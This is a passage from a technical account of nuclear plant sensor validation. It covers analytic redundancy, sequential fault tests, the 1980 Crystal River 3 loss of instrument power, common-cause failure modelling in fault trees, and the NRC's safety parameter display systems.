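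The calculated value reveals a shared fault only if the cause of that fault has not also affected the calculation's inputs. If technicians had adjusted the steam flow meter to match the two bad feedwater meters, it would read 525, the calculation would give 530, and all the values would agree. The error must also be large enough to detect. If both feedwater meters read only 15 too high, at 520, they still agree with the calculated 505 to within the allowed 20.

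Los Alamos Technical Associates studied this use of validation for EPRI in *An evaluation of the use of signal validation techniques*. The report concludes that a properly implemented system, using a probability-based method to weigh the evidence, "appears to provide successful protection" against common-cause faults and could essentially eliminate a safety concern about the vessel level gauges of boiling water reactors. This is encouraging because gauges of this kind misled the crew at Fukushima Daiichi, but much depends on proper implementation. A calculated level would have helped there only if it came from measurements that did not rely on the overheated reference legs, and the plant had also lost most of its instrument power.

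### Small models instead of one large one

Some researchers used one large model to predict many sensor readings at once, then compared the predictions with the actual readings. Ray and colleagues object that such methods must solve many differential equations in real time, and that changes in the plant can more easily make them inaccurate.

Meijer and colleagues instead built a set of small models. Each used only information from physically adjacent equipment and took already validated estimates as inputs. In the feedwater example, the program would first check the steam flow meters against each other, then pass the validated steam flow to the feedwater calculation. The models could stay simple, and engineers could divide a whole plant into segments and run the segments in parallel on separate computers.

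Small models also make disagreements easier to trace. When the feedwater calculation disagrees with the meters, an engineer has only a few inputs and one physical law to check, whereas with a model of the whole plant, the cause could be almost anywhere.

The order of the checks matters, though. If the program uses steam flow to validate feedwater flow and feedwater flow to validate steam flow, two wrong values can each make the other appear valid. It has to start with quantities that have enough real sensors to be checked on their own. Even then, an undetected error carries into the next calculation. Suppose the validated steam flow is 15 too high, so that the calculated feedwater flow is 520 when the true flow is 505. A working feedwater meter that reads 6 too low shows 499. The difference is 21, just over the limit, so the program finds a conflict even though the feedwater meter is within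 its error bound.

### Relations over time

The feedwater balance above works only while the level is steady. When the level is changing, the program has to compare readings taken at different moments. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) extended parity space to such relations. The list m can include earlier readings as well as current ones, and V again gives combinations that should equal zero if nothing has failed.

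Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, give a simple example with a velocity sensor and an accelerometer. Over a short interval, the change in velocity should equal the acceleration multiplied by the length of the interval:

residual = velocity now − previous velocity − interval × previous acceleration

The two sensors measure different things, so no direct comparison between them is possible. Over time, each can still check the other.

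A steam generator's water balance has the same form, with level in place of velocity and inflow minus outflow in place of acceleration. If inflow exceeds outflow by 20 kilograms per second for 60 seconds, the vessel gains 1,200 kilograms of water. At a density of 750 kilograms per cubic meter, this water occupies 1.6 cubic meters, so the level in a vessel with a cross-section of 10 square meters should rise by 0.16 meters. The residual is the measured change in level minus this expected change. The table shows how the residual responds to several faults when the program compares readings one minute apart.

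| Fault | Effect on the residual |
|---|---|
| Level gauge always reads 0.3 m too high | None; the bias is in both level readings and cancels |
| Level gauge suddenly jumps up by 0.3 m | +0.3 m for one minute, then back to zero |
| Level gauge sticks | None while the flows balance; −0.16 m per minute during the surplus above |
| Feedwater meter reads 5 kg/s too high | −0.04 m every minute |
| Feedwater and steam meters both read 5 kg/s too high | None; the errors cancel in the surplus |

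The check therefore detects a constant bias in a flow meter well but cannot detect one in a level gauge. If the gauge's reading suddenly jumps, the alarm lasts only while the program is still comparing new readings with those from before the jump. Unless the program stores the alarm, it will accept the gauge again a minute later, although the gauge is still wrong. A second level gauge would reveal the bias, provided it did not have the same bias.

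A plant failure can produce the same residual as a failed sensor. If a tube inside the steam generator breaks, water from the core's circuit pours in. A leak of 20 kilograms per second raises the level by 0.16 meters a minute, although the flow meters show no surplus inflow. A feedwater meter reading 20 kilograms per second too low has the same effect on the residual. The water balance cannot distinguish the leak from the meter fault, but comparison with a second feedwater meter could. A radiation monitor on the steam line could too, since water from the core is radioactive.

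In some cases, a sensor can be checked against its own earlier readings. Tsai and Chou (1993), in *Sensor Fault Detection with the Single Sensor Parity Relation*, relate successive readings using the known behavior of the system. If a temperature difference shrinks by 10% every minute, for example, each minute's reading should be 0.9 times the one before, and a sudden jump breaks the pattern. A constant bias of 10 degrees, however, leaves a residual of only 1 degree, because the value predicted from the previous reading already includes 9 degrees of the bias. A change in the cooling rate will also make a working sensor look faulty.

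### Why boiling breaks the water balance

The calculation above assumed that the level depends only on how much water is in the steam generator, but it also depends on the volume of steam bubbles in that water. When the turbine suddenly draws more steam, the pressure drops, the bubbles expand and more water boils, so the level rises even though the steam generator is losing water. Engineers call this swell. A surge of cool feedwater causes the opposite effect, called shrink. It condenses some of the bubbles, so the level falls even though the amount of water is growing.

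Suppose the water contains 10 cubic meters of bubbles, and a drop in pressure expands them to 12 over one minute. In a vessel with a cross-section of 10 square meters, this raises the level by 0.2 meters. During that minute, steam leaves 20 kilograms per second faster than feedwater arrives, so the water balance predicts a fall of 0.16 meters. The gauge shows a rise of 0.04 meters. The residual is 0.2 meters, larger than the effect of many real faults, so a program that relies on the water balance will report a sensor fault even though all the sensors are working. The crew at Three Mile Island saw a similar effect when boiling elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into the pressurizer.

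Comparing readings further apart in time helps to detect a biased flow meter only if its error is larger than the combined ordinary errors the program must allow for. The effect of the bubbles stays at around 0.2 meters, while the effect of a biased flow meter grows every minute, but so does the effect of ordinary errors in healthy flow meters. If those errors can total 10 kilograms per second, they can add 0.08 meters per minute, so the program must allow a residual of 0.2 meters plus 0.08 for every minute between readings. If everything else reads correctly, a meter that is wrong by 20 kilograms per second produces 0.16 meters per minute and crosses this limit after two and a half minutes, while one that is wrong by 10 never crosses it.

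The designer can also add pressure to the model and calculate how much the bubbles expand. This improves the prediction but complicates the model, adding quantities that are hard to measure, such as the volume of steam below the surface. Alternatively, the program can widen the error bound whenever the pressure changes quickly, as Ray and colleagues did for their slow gamma-ray sensor, but it will then miss larger faults while the bound is wide.

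### Adding up evidence over many samples

All these checks compare a residual with a fixed limit. If the limit is high enough to tolerate ordinary noise, a small fault can stay below it for a long time. A sequential test accumulates weak evidence across samples until there is enough to justify a decision. Ray, Desai and Deyst (1983), in *On-Line Fault Diagnosis in a Nuclear Reactor by Sequential Testing*, demonstrated this in a working reactor. *Fault detection in multiply redundant measurement systems* (1988) did so with a modified version of the sequential probability ratio test, the best-known test of this type.

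The basic test compares two explanations of the residuals. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The residual *r* of a healthy sensor averages 0, and the fault of interest would shift the average to 1. For each new sample, the program calculates how much likelier the residual is under the fault than without it, and takes the logarithm:

−(*r* − 1)²/2 + *r*²/2 = *r* − 0.5

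The program adds this number to a running score, which falls by an average of 0.5 per sample if the sensor is healthy and rises by an average of 0.5 if it is faulty. The program declares a fault when the score reaches an upper limit. If the score reaches a lower limit, it declares the sensor healthy and restarts the score from zero.

If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing the fault, the limits are about 6.9 and −4.6. Detecting the fault then takes about 14 samples, or 3 to 14 seconds at the one to five samples per second that Ray and colleagues took at MIT. A test of single readings with the same chance of a false alarm would need a limit of 3.09, and a fault of this size would push a given reading over that limit less than 2% of the time.

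The 0.1% chance of a false alarm applies to every run of the test. A healthy sensor takes about nine samples to reach the lower limit. At one sample per second, the program completes more than 9,000 runs a day, so it could raise about nine false alarms a day for each sensor. Cutting the chance to one in a million reduces this to about one false alarm every three and a half months. However, it also raises the upper limit to 13.8, and the fault then takes about 28 samples to detect, twice as long as before. The longer delay is worth accepting for a slow drift, but it may be too long for a sensor that feeds an automatic control.

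The test just described is more sensitive than the simple comparison of pairs, but it relies on more assumptions. The comparison needs only an error bound for each sensor, which engineers can often take from the manufacturer's tolerances. The test needs a description of how the noise behaves, and it treats each sample as independent evidence. If boiling pushes a level reading up for 20 seconds, a test that samples once a second counts that single event as 20 pieces of evidence and can reach its upper limit even though the gauge is working correctly.

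Chow (1980), in *Failure Detection System Design Methodology*, examined this choice between speed and accuracy. He divided fault detection into two stages, one that calculates residuals and one that decides what they mean. For the second stage, he assigned penalties to delays, false alarms and wrong identifications, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected penalty. The best rule was impossible to compute, so he designed approximations, including some that use only a sliding window of recent residuals. Better decision rules have limits, however. If the model produces a large residual when nothing has failed, collecting more samples only strengthens the false indication of a fault.

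### Choosing relations that tolerate a wrong model

For this reason, Chow put the main defense against model errors in the first stage. He took the idea from earlier work on aircraft sensors by Deckert and others. An aircraft's velocity and acceleration are related in two ways. Acceleration is by definition the rate of change of velocity, which holds for any aircraft in any weather. Acceleration also depends on velocity through aerodynamic forces, but engineers know this relation only from experiments, and it can be quite inaccurate. A check based on the definition still works when the aerodynamic relation is wrong.

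Lou and colleagues explain why fault detection is so sensitive to this choice. Control systems and filters are usually designed to keep errors small and smooth out rapid changes, but a fault detector has to amplify sudden deviations so that a failure shows up quickly. If an error in the model causes a deviation that looks like a failure, the detector amplifies that too.

Chow and Willsky turned the choice of relations into a calculation. The designer specifies a range for each uncertain quantity, then picks the coefficients that keep the worst residual of a healthy system as small as possible. In the water balance, for example, suppose the density of the water could be anywhere from 700 to 800 kilograms per cubic meter. The surplus of 20 kilograms per second for a minute would then raise the level by between 0.171 and 0.150 meters. A program that assumes the lowest density could be wrong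 by 0.021 meters, but predicting the midpoint of the two levels reduces the largest possible error to 0.011 meters. Either error is small compared with the 0.2 meters that bubbles can cause, so a designer should worry much more about pressure changes than about density.

This calculation becomes very demanding for a large system. Lou and colleagues also point out that it has to be repeated for each additional relation, and that its answer holds for one operating condition. In their alternative, the designer builds a single matrix to represent the uncertain system and applies a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to it. This produces a complete list of relations ranked from most to least reliable. The designer can use the best few, or compare two possible sets of sensors to see which allows more reliable checks. One list for all conditions is convenient, but Lou and colleagues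 accept that adapting the relations as conditions change would be better in some systems.

Both methods guard only against uncertainties the designer anticipated. Relations chosen to tolerate a range of water densities would still have failed at Three Mile Island if they assumed there was no steam outside the pressurizer.

### When a wrong model condemns a good sensor

With analytic redundancy, a calculated value may lead the program to reject the only correct reading. In the earlier example, the good feedwater meter reads 506 kilograms per second and the faulty one reads 530. If the steam flow meter also reads 23 too high, the calculation gives 528, which agrees with the faulty meter. The program then rejects the good meter and reports about 529, when the true flow is 505. With just the two real meters, it would have reported a disagreement without choosing between them, which would have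 been better.

This problem has occurred in aircraft. *Application of Analytical Redundancy* (1985) describes an aircraft with two of each essential sensor, where calculated values let the system keep working after one of a pair had failed. Because of false alarms, the engineers had to redesign and tune their models considerably before they were good enough. Even then, the program made errors in extreme turbulence, when a pilot most needs every good sensor.

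A model that works in one plant may be wrong in another. At MIT, Ray and colleagues used a single temperature for the fuel and coolant, which was reasonable because the fuel was less than 8 °C hotter than the coolant. They warned that the fuel in a commercial reactor is much hotter than the coolant, so the model would need more equations. Their calculated temperature difference also differed slightly from the sensor readings just after large changes in power, because they had simplified the time water takes to travel through the pipes.

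The designers had several answers. The calculated value has only one vote, so it cannot overrule two real sensors that agree. It does harm only when one of the sensors is faulty and the calculated value happens to agree with it. The inputs must first pass their own checks, and a steam flow meter reading 23 too high would probably have failed a comparison with a second meter. The error bound of the calculation can also be wide where the model is weak.

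These answers are convincing while the plant runs normally and failures occur one at a time. They are less convincing in an accident, when several inputs may fail together and the plant may no longer behave as any of the models assume. The rule that inputs must be validated first also requires enough good sensors to start from, and many plants lacked three sensors for steam flow, one of the inputs in this example.

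*A calibration and estimation filter for multiply redundant measurement systems* describes a program that corrects small errors before they grow into disagreements. It continually recalibrates the sensors that agree with one another and gives less weight to any sensor that seems likely to have failed. This should reduce false rejections, because it brings the readings of healthy sensors that have drifted slightly apart back together. But the program has no independent standard to calibrate against, so if two of three sensors drift upward together, slowly enough to stay within their error bounds, it can adjust the third, correct sensor to match them.

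## Loss of instrument power at Crystal River 3, and how risk analysts count shared faults

At 2:23 p.m. on 26 February 1980, a short circuit at Crystal River Unit 3 in Florida cut power to much of the plant's instrumentation while the reactor was running at full power. Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactor, along with those at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. The plant's non-nuclear instrumentation processes temperatures, pressures, levels and flows for the control room and the automatic controls. About 70% of it stopped working or became inaccurate, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-10* (1980). In *OPE Evaluation of the Impact of Post TMI-2 NRC Requirements*, a review for the NRC's commissioners, Hanrahan (1980) estimated that the control room lost about half of its normal indications.

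The fault was in the electronics, so the sensors in the pipes could be working correctly while the control room showed wrong values. Many of these values looked reasonable.

| Signal | Value after the power loss | What the automatic controls did |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-leg temperature | 570°F; had been 557°F | Raised several false alarms |
| Average coolant temperature | 570°F, too low | Withdrew control rods; power rose to 103% |
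| Hot-leg temperature | 570°F, too low | Cut feedwater to almost nothing, together with the flow signal |
| Coolant flow | 40 million pounds per hour in each loop, too low | Same as above |
| Turbine steam pressure | 900 psi, too high | Opened the turbine valves slightly |

All three temperature readings went to 570°F, probably because their signals fell to zero volts, the midpoint of the electrical range. Babcock & Wilcox plants displayed these temperatures on a scale from 520 to 620°F, whose midpoint is 570°F.

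The automatic control system, which coordinated the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine, acted on the false values. It limited feedwater to the amount the coolant had enough heat to boil, and the low temperature and flow signals indicated little heat. As a result, the reactor was producing more power just as the steam generators lost the water needed to carry the heat away. Coolant pressure rose, and the reactor shut down at 2,300 psi, 14 seconds after the short circuit.

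The relief valve on the pressurizer had already opened, even though the pressure was not high. When the positive 24-volt supply failed, the valve's control circuits changed state and signaled it to open. A latch then held it open. The latch should have released when the pressure fell, but it could not release without the negative 24-volt supply, which had also tripped.

### Twenty-one minutes without the instruments

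The operators could see that reactor pressure was falling. About two and a half minutes after the power loss, an alarm indicated a high level in the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge, and they closed the block valve. The crew at Three Mile Island had taken more than two hours to close theirs. Hanrahan credits the faster response to the training that plants introduced after that accident. Crystal River had not yet installed the ultrasonic instruments that would have detected flow through the relief valve.

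Emergency injection started automatically when the pressure reached 1,500 psi. The operators judged that they didn't have enough information to justify stopping it, and the NRC later agreed. At about 2:30 the coolant was only 8°F below its boiling point, and some water in the core may have boiled. Three minutes later, thermocouples at the top of the core showed a margin of 100°F below boiling. The operators kept full injection running until they had their instruments back and could confirm the margin.

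Because of this caution, the pumps filled the pressurizer completely, and about ten minutes into the event a safety valve opened and began to pass water. About 43,000 gallons of coolant ended up in the containment building. Hanrahan was concerned that these valves were designed for steam and that operators could not isolate one that stuck open.

The relief valve must have burst the disk on the discharge tank, because the timeline attached to the NRC notice shows pressure in the building already rising at 2:27, about six minutes before the safety valve opened. The notice itself attributes the burst to the safety valve.

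One steam generator boiled dry after it lost its feedwater. Its pressure fell below 600 psi, and an automatic system designed to respond to a broken steam line closed all the feedwater and steam valves serving it. The pressure reading was correct, but no steam line had broken, and the system had isolated a steam generator that needed water. Twenty minutes later, cold emergency feedwater lowered the pressure in the other steam generator and triggered the same response. The operators had to bypass the system for both steam generators.

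The crew's first attempt to restore instrument power failed. The second succeeded, 21 minutes after the short circuit, when they removed a power supply monitoring module that had kept the breakers from closing. Meanwhile, the plant computer had become overloaded and stopped supplying new data until its printer caught up. A diagnostic aid that took its readings from that computer would have been using old values.

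### The saturation meter

The short circuit began in a card for a new saturation meter, which compares temperature with pressure to calculate how far the coolant is from boiling. The NRC had required these meters after Three Mile Island. Hanrahan found that a technician had installed the card without being able to see its connector. The card went in at a slight angle, and about two weeks later a pin touched a grounded bolt.

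The operators also used four of the new meters, which still worked, to follow the margin to boiling throughout the event. The plant's staff had built an extra display from an oscilloscope, which traced how temperature and pressure changed together. Comparing temperature and pressure was useful, but the equipment that did so shared a power supply with the readings it was meant to check.

Hanrahan attributed part of the problem to haste. He counted about 80 new requirements that the NRC had issued since the accident. Each looked beneficial by itself, but nobody had analyzed them together, and the tight deadlines left too little time for careful engineering.

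### Which checks would have worked

A range check would have accepted every value in the table. A vote or parity-space test using three hot-leg sensors would also have failed if at least two of the sensors shared the lost power supply.

A check on the rate of change would have caught the fault immediately, because the cold-leg reading rose by 13°F in half a second or less, far faster than the water in a large pipe can warm up. But the program would have to store this alarm, because the false reading stayed steady afterward.

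Comparing the hot leg with the cold leg would also have worked. If both were at 570°F, the coolant would be carrying no heat out of the core, yet the neutron detectors showed a reactor at full power and the generator's output was rising. This check is strongest before the shutdown, which came only 14 seconds later. After a shutdown, the real temperature difference between the legs shrinks, so equal readings are less suspicious.

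The hot-leg display could also be checked against the core thermocouples, since water leaving the core flows straight into the hot legs. At 2:33 the highest thermocouple reading was 560°F. A hot-leg display stuck at 570°F would have differed by only 10°F, which a program with wide error bounds might accept. By 2:44 the thermocouple readings had fallen to 531°F, and the difference would have been 39°F.

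Any of these checks could show that something was wrong, but finding the cause requires knowing how the instruments are wired. Suppose five signals share a power supply, and each signal fails on its own about once in 100,000 hours, as does the supply. In any given hour, the chance that all five signals fail independently is 1 in 10²⁵, while the chance that the supply fails is 1 in 100,000. A program with a record of which instruments share a supply can therefore attribute a simultaneous jump to the supply and mark every reading from it as doubtful, including those that still look normal. Without that record, the program treats the jump as five separate faults and may reject the few good readings because they disagree with the majority.

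A voltage monitor on the supply would be even simpler. Crystal River had alarms for the supply, but the alarm panel did not register the signal that the negative supply had tripped.

### Earlier failures and Bulletin 79-27

The same weakness had appeared in March 1978 at Rancho Seco, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in California. An operator replacing a light bulb in a control panel dropped it and shorted an instrument supply. About two-thirds of the non-nuclear signals failed. The controls cut off feedwater, the reactor shut down, and the steam generators dried out. When feedwater returned, it cooled the reactor by roughly 300°F in about an hour while the pressure remained high, a combination that puts severe stress on a reactor vessel. No single automatic response to a loss of instrument power would have suited both plants, because Crystal River had too little cooling at first and Rancho Seco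 later had too much.

Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina lost its instrument power in November 1979 when an inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current, blew its fuses and failed to switch to its backup. The control room lost almost all its reactor coolant readings, except for one pressure recorder. An operator restored them about three minutes later by going to the equipment room and switching the power over by hand.

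Twenty days after the Oconee event, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-27* (1979) ordered plants to examine every electrical bus, or distribution point, that powered the instruments and controls needed for a safe shutdown. For each bus, plants had to identify the alarm that would signal a loss of power, list everything connected to the bus, and work out what would happen if the bus failed. They also had to write procedures for operators covering which other instruments to use and how to restore power.

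Plants had 90 days to reply, so their answers were due on 28 February 1980, two days after the event at Crystal River. The inverter there kept working, and only some of the supplies it fed were lost, so a plant that considered only the complete loss of an inverter could have missed the problem. The NRC had meant the bulletin to cover individual supplies too, but an early look at the replies showed that some plants had read it more thoroughly than others.

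The NRC later made its review of the replies part of a broader study of how control systems affect safety. The problem recurred at Rancho Seco and Crystal River in 1984. At Crystal River, the other half of the instrument system lost power, and the NRC reported that operators recognized the false readings at once and switched to a redundant set of instruments with its own power supply. The *Licensee Event Report* (1984) on that failure lists installing a redundant 24-volt supply among the plant's corrective actions.

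### From one failed part to its effects

The bulletin's instructions closely resemble a failure modes and effects analysis, in which an engineer lists the ways each component can fail, then traces each failure through the connected equipment to its effect on the plant. The entries below use the events at Crystal River.

| Failure | Effect on signals and valves | Effect on the plant | Sign in the control room |
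|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 24-volt supply shorts | Temperatures go to 570°F; relief valve opens | Feedwater stops; coolant escapes | Many readings jump together |
| Negative 24-volt supply trips | Relief valve's latch cannot release | Valve stays open after pressure falls | Alarm for the lost supply, if the panel registers it |
| Steam generator's level transmitter loses power | Level reading is lost | Steam generator can boil dry unnoticed | Steam pressure falls |

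The entries for the relief valve show why "loses power" is too vague a description. When the circuit lost power, its output was the same as a command to open the valve. The engineer has to know what each output does without power, and whether the equipment downstream will treat that output as a real signal.

Whether an analysis finds a shared fault also depends on which equipment it covers. The card serving the new saturation meter was meant to separate the meter from the instrument signals, but it drew power from the same supply as the instruments. An engineer who studied only the meter could reasonably have concluded that its failure was harmless, since operators had managed without it before.

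In August 1979, six months before the event, Babcock & Wilcox published a reliability analysis of its control system that recommended improving these power supplies. Hanrahan supported a later proposal to divide the supplies into smaller groups, so that one short circuit would affect fewer instruments.

This type of analysis usually examines one failure at a time, so it is poor at finding combinations of failures that are harmless separately. Hanrahan urged the NRC to make more use of fault trees, which are designed to find such combinations.

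### From a bad outcome to its causes

A fault tree starts with an unwanted result and works backward. Suppose a diagnostic aid uses the median of three hot-leg temperature channels, and the unwanted result is a wrong median. This can happen if any two channels are wrong or if a supply common to all three fails. Calling the channels A, B and C, the smallest sets of failures that produce the result are:

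- A and B
- A and C
- B and C
- the shared supply

The first three sets each require two failures, while the last requires only one. Analysts look for such single failures first because redundancy does not protect against them.

To put numbers on the tree, suppose each channel has a probability of 0.01 of being wrong when the aid needs it. If the channels failed independently, the probability that at least two were wrong would be

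3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects all three. The probability of a separate failure is then 0.009 per channel, and the probability of a shared one is 0.001. The two contributions are:

- two or more separate failures: 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.00024
- the shared cause: 0.001

The total is about 0.00124, or 1 in 800, and the shared cause accounts for about 80% of it. The median is wrong four times as often as before, even though each channel is just as reliable. Analysts call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, here 0.1.

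Increasing the number of channels from three to five lowers the total by less than a fifth. The median of five is wrong only if at least three channels are wrong, which reduces the contribution from separate failures from 0.00024 to about 0.000007, but the shared cause still contributes 0.001. On these numbers, keeping three channels and separating their power supplies would help more if it halved the shared fraction to 5%, because the total would then fall by more than a third, to about 0.00077.

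The calculation overstates the danger of separate failures, because the median is still the good reading if one channel fails high and another fails low. Loss of a power supply, however, can send all the channels to the same value, as it did with the temperature readings at Crystal River.

### Where the shared fraction comes from

The result depends heavily on beta. In the example, the total is about 0.0004 if beta is 1% and about 0.0022 if beta is 20%. Beta is hard to measure because shared failures are rare, so analysts combine records from many plants and judge which past events could happen at the plant they are studying. At Crystal River, engineers found a second misaligned card that had not yet caused a short circuit. Analysts must judge whether to count it as a shared failure, a near miss or nothing at all, and such choices can change beta considerably when there are few events.

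The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, but Crystal River lost only some of its instruments. More detailed models give separate probabilities for a cause that affects two channels out of three. If the fault tree already includes the power supply separately, the analyst must exclude supply failures from beta to avoid counting them twice.

### When the fault also starts the accident

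At Crystal River, the same short circuit caused the accident and removed the readings that operators needed to handle it. In the arithmetic so far, the faulty readings are present only by coincidence when an accident begins.

Suppose instrument power fails once in ten years and takes 21 minutes to restore. It is then out of service about four millionths of the time. If the reactor shuts down unexpectedly five times a year for unrelated reasons, a shutdown will coincide with a loss of instrument power about once in 50,000 years. But if each loss of instrument power also shuts down the reactor, the two will occur together once in ten years, or 5,000 times as often.

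A risk model therefore has to treat the power failure as a possible start of an accident and include its effects on all later events. Once the power is lost, the probability that the readings fail, the relief valve opens, and feedwater stops is close to one. If the model instead gives each of these events its own small probability and multiplies them, the sequence looks practically impossible.

### False readings that prompt a wrong action

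Most early risk models included the chance that operators would fail to do something necessary, such as starting a pump. A false reading can also lead them to do something harmful, such as stopping a pump. This is harder to model because there are many possible false readings. A plant with 100 important instruments has 100 single failures to study, but 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, even before the analyst considers whether each failed instrument reads high, low or in the middle.

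Fire makes the problem more pressing because many cables run close together. When insulation burns, a live wire can touch another and create a false signal instead of just cutting off the real one. NUREG/CR-6850, the fire risk guidance that EPRI and the NRC published in 2005, directs analysts to identify instruments whose false readings could mislead operators and to trace those instruments' cables through the plant to determine which fires would affect them. The evidence on how often burning cables produce false signals comes from fire tests and expert judgment, and most of it concerns control cables rather than cables that carry sensor readings.

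NUREG-1921, the 2012 companion guidance on human error in fires, helps analysts find the harmful actions. They search the plant's procedures for steps where one false alarm or reading would be enough to make an operator act. For example, an alarm procedure might tell the operator to stop a pump when its bearing temperature is high. If the procedure requires confirmation from another instrument that the fire would not affect, analysts can usually leave the action out of the analysis. American practice usually requires analysts to consider false readings from one instrument at a time.

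This limit keeps the work manageable, and Crystal River offers some support for it. When many readings failed together, the operators realized they couldn't trust the readings and kept injection running. One believable false reading on an otherwise normal panel might have been more likely to mislead them. But the limit is risky where several false readings are consistent with each other. Requiring confirmation gives no protection if the confirming instrument uses the same power supply or its cable runs through the same fire.

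ATHEANA, a method that the NRC developed in the 1990s and published in revised form in 2000, has no fixed limit on the number of false readings. Analysts begin with an unsafe action and ask what combination of plant conditions, readings, training and procedures would make it seem right. They then estimate how likely each combination is and how likely the crew would be to take the action in those circumstances:

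probability of the action = sum over all contexts of (probability of the context × probability of the action in that context)

As an invented example, suppose a false high level reading is present in one out of every 1,000 leaks, and that crews who see it stop injection 30% of the time. In all other leaks they stop it wrongly once in 10,000. The total probability is then

0.001 × 0.3 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0004

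The false reading is present in only 0.1% of leaks but accounts for three-quarters of the total. A designer who saw only an average over all leaks would miss this and have no reason to fix the level instrument first.

The weak point is the 30%, which is usually an estimate that operators, trainers and other experts agree on after discussing the scenario, because real cases are too rare to count. If they had agreed on 3%, the total would drop by about two-thirds. Each scenario also takes a lot of work, so analysts tend to reserve the method for a few important ones. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA (2022), is quicker to apply and includes missing or misleading information among the conditions that make errors more likely.

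### Designs with no failure rate

All these calculations need a probability that a reading is wrong. Analysts can estimate this probability from past failures for a component that wears out or shorts. The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island had no such probability, because its design made it misleading every time the valve stuck open.

Suppose again that the valve sticks open in 2% of cases, and that a risk model treats the lamp as a position sensor with a 1% failure rate. The model gives a probability of 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, that the valve is open while the lamp indicates that it is closed. The true probability is 0.02, 100 times as high, and better data on how often lamps fail would not correct the error.

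Analysts can represent such a design in ATHEANA by treating the lamp as certain to mislead whenever the valve is stuck. They first have to discover the problem, which they can do by tracing each indicator's wiring back to its source, asking operators what they would conclude from a display, and studying earlier events. A model that included the Davis-Besse incident of 1977 would have given the Three Mile Island crew's mistake a substantial probability, whereas one based only on component failure rates would have left it out.

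## Safety parameter displays, 1982 to 1989: what happened when unchecked data reached operators

Later in 1980, the year of the Crystal River failure, the NRC decided that every American nuclear plant should have a safety parameter display system, or SPDS. This computer display brings together the readings operators need to judge whether the reactor is safe. At Three Mile Island the crew had to gather such readings from separate panels. In December 1982 the NRC set out what the display had to do, and in 1985 it began checking what plants had installed.

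### What the NRC required

The display had to run continuously in a place convenient for the operators, and it had to cover at least five safety functions:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core and removal of its heat
- integrity of the reactor coolant system
- control of radioactivity
- conditions in the containment building

Each plant chose the variables to represent these functions. The NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System (SPDS)* (1984), the plan its reviewers followed, compares the display to the basic flight instruments in an aircraft. The reviewers set aside a secondary use, finding the cause of a problem, which researchers later pursued with expert systems.

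The NRC held the display to a lower standard than the instruments around it. The display did not have to withstand an earthquake or keep working after any single failure, because operators would still have their ordinary gauges. Plants did have to isolate it electrically from the safety systems, write procedures for working without it, and train operators to use them. These procedures help operators switch to the gauges if the screen goes dark, but nothing prompts them to look elsewhere if it shows a believable wrong number.

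For that reason, the reviewers also had to confirm that each design included a way to ensure valid data. The NRC suggested comparing redundant sensors before displaying a value, and using analytic redundancy with documented and tested equations. It warned designers to identify the conditions in which those equations stop being valid, such as when the coolant in a pressurized water reactor turns into a mixture of water and steam, as it had at Three Mile Island.

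Where practical, the display was also supposed to mark data as validated, unvalidated or invalid. An unvalidated reading can still help a trained operator who knows it has not been confirmed. Another suggestion was a simple way to detect stale data. The screen would include a clock that advanced only while the system was working properly, so operators could tell from a stopped clock that the display had frozen.

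All of this was guidance, and plants could meet the requirement in other ways. The owner of an operating plant could also install a display without prior approval. In that case, the NRC reviewed the plans only for serious safety questions or serious inadequacies, and made its full evaluation in an audit after installation.

### Why a computed status needs checked inputs

An ordinary gauge shows the reading of one sensor, but an SPDS may show the result of several calculations. In a simple hypothetical design, the computer averages the pressure sensors, looks up the boiling point at that pressure, and subtracts the hot-leg temperature. If the margin is less than 50°F, it turns a box labeled "core cooling" from green to red. One bad pressure sensor can keep the box green, and the operator, who sees only the color, cannot tell from it that a sensor is at fault.

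The calculation also removes a check that operators make by eye. When three pressure gauges sit side by side on a panel, a needle at the end of its scale stands out. If the computer replaces them with one average, operators can no longer see the disagreement. The same average may also feed the coolant system integrity box. Two green boxes then appear to confirm each other, although both depend on the same bad sensor.

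### EPRI's validation software

EPRI wanted to give plants software that would check these inputs. *Epri-Sponsored Demonstration of Signal Validation at BWR and PWR Nuclear Stations* (Deutsch, Deyst and colleagues, 1985) describes two demonstrations still under development, one for an operating boiling water reactor and one for an operating pressurized water reactor. Several smaller demonstrations ran on personal computers, according to the paper, and EPRI and Babcock & Wilcox intended to offer the finished software to other plants.

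The pressurized water reactor was Northeast Utilities' Millstone 2 in Connecticut. A 1986 progress report, *Validation and integration of critical PWR signals for safety parameter display systems*, explains the design method. Engineers started with the safety functions, listed the variables that defined each one, and listed the sensors that measured each variable. The number of sensors determined which validation technique they used.

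By then the engineers had preliminary programs for variables measured by several sensors of the same kind. The modules that used complex relations between different quantities were still at the conceptual stage. These modules were harder to develop, but they were the ones that could detect a fault shared by every sensor of one kind.

The final report, *Validation of critical signals for the safety parameter display system*, appeared in 1987. The engineers had produced designs and software for 15 variables serving six safety functions, which utility advisers had chosen as a common need. The designs covered Millstone 2, built by Combustion Engineering, and its neighbor Millstone 3, built by Westinghouse.

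The engineers tested the software off-line, meaning that it was not connected to a running plant. They used three kinds of data:

- Recordings from plant sensors contain real noise and real calibration differences, but recordings of normal operation include few serious faults.
- Simulations from RETRAN, a program that calculates how a reactor behaves during disturbances, can include accidents, but the simulated plant obeys RETRAN's equations.
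- Artificial data made the software run through its various logical branches, which can expose programming errors but says little about how well the method suits a real plant.

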